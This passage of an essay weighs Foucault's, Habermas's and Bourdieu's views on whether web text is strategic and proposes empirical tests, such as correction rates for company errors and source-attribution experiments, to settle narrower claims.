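This is a strong reason not to treat a low count as proof that the web is free of power. For the same reason, critics who call a low promotional share irrelevant can't cite a high one as support. A web full of advertisements wouldn't show that encyclopedias carry power, since advertisements have strategic writers and an encyclopedia article doesn't need one to carry power.

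*Foucault's Ethics of Power* discusses a further objection from Habermas and the philosopher Charles Taylor. They accuse Foucault of a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of making his argument conflicts with what he argues. Taylor thinks Foucault's histories work as criticism only if freedom and truth are real goods, which Foucault is said to reject. Anyone who publishes an essay arguing that all text is strategic, and expects readers to accept it because of the evidence, faces a similar problem.

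Foucault noticed a milder form of this problem in other critics. He wrote that people who denounce sexual repression gain a "speaker's benefit", because they seem to put themselves beyond the reach of power. People who say that all discourse is strategic may gain the same benefit. But a self-interested speaker can still be right, so exposing a writer's interest is not enough to refute the text.

### Definitions that fit every text

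McCloskey's list of occupations shows how easily a category can grow to cover everything. She sets aside firefighters, pilots and construction labourers as jobs with little persuasion, but notes that each involves some. Firefighters sometimes have to persuade people urgently in a burning building, and labourers have to get their workmates to cooperate. If every job that involves any persuasion counted in full, the share would approach 100 percent. Her estimate remains informative because she weights each job by how much of it is persuasion, and gives some jobs a weight of zero.

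If the universal version of the claim is true by definition, it has no such limit. The share is 100 percent before and after filtering, in Czech and in English, and even on a web with no advertising, so it gives no information about what people write. Critics would also still need to distinguish a tide table from a fake review. If they did this by separating "strategic" texts meant mainly to serve the writer from those meant mainly to inform, they would be back at the original question.

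Habermas's side can also find support in every text. If every speech act, including a lie, raises a claim to sincerity, then every page of search spam appeals to communicative standards. So the two sides can each report a figure of 100 percent for the same texts, one counting strategy and the other the conditions of mutual understanding. These figures are compatible, and neither is a measurement.

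Both sides could accept evidence about narrower claims. Habermas associated communicative action with family life, everyday life and civil society, so a rising share of paid posts in patient forums or neighbourhood groups would count against his theory more than any number of product pages would. Researchers could measure that share by sampling the same forums every year.

Researchers could also test whether writers respond to reasons, which is closer to Habermas's definition than any label based on wording. They might find two factual errors on each of 200 company websites, one that helps sales and a neutral one that doesn't affect them, and report both. If the companies corrected 60 percent of the neutral errors but only 20 percent of the profitable ones, that would be good evidence that sales mattered more to them than accuracy. Similar rates would be harder to interpret, because a company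 may correct its mistakes just to protect its reputation.

Researchers could test Bourdieu's view by varying the source of a text while keeping the words the same. For example, they could show people one paragraph about a medicine and attribute it to a professor, an encyclopedia or an anonymous blogger. If readers believed all three equally, that would be evidence against the idea that persuasion depends largely on the speaker's authority. If they believed the professor more, that would only partly support Bourdieu, because it can be reasonable to trust someone who probably knows the subject. A better test would compare speakers who are equally expert but differ in accent or social class.
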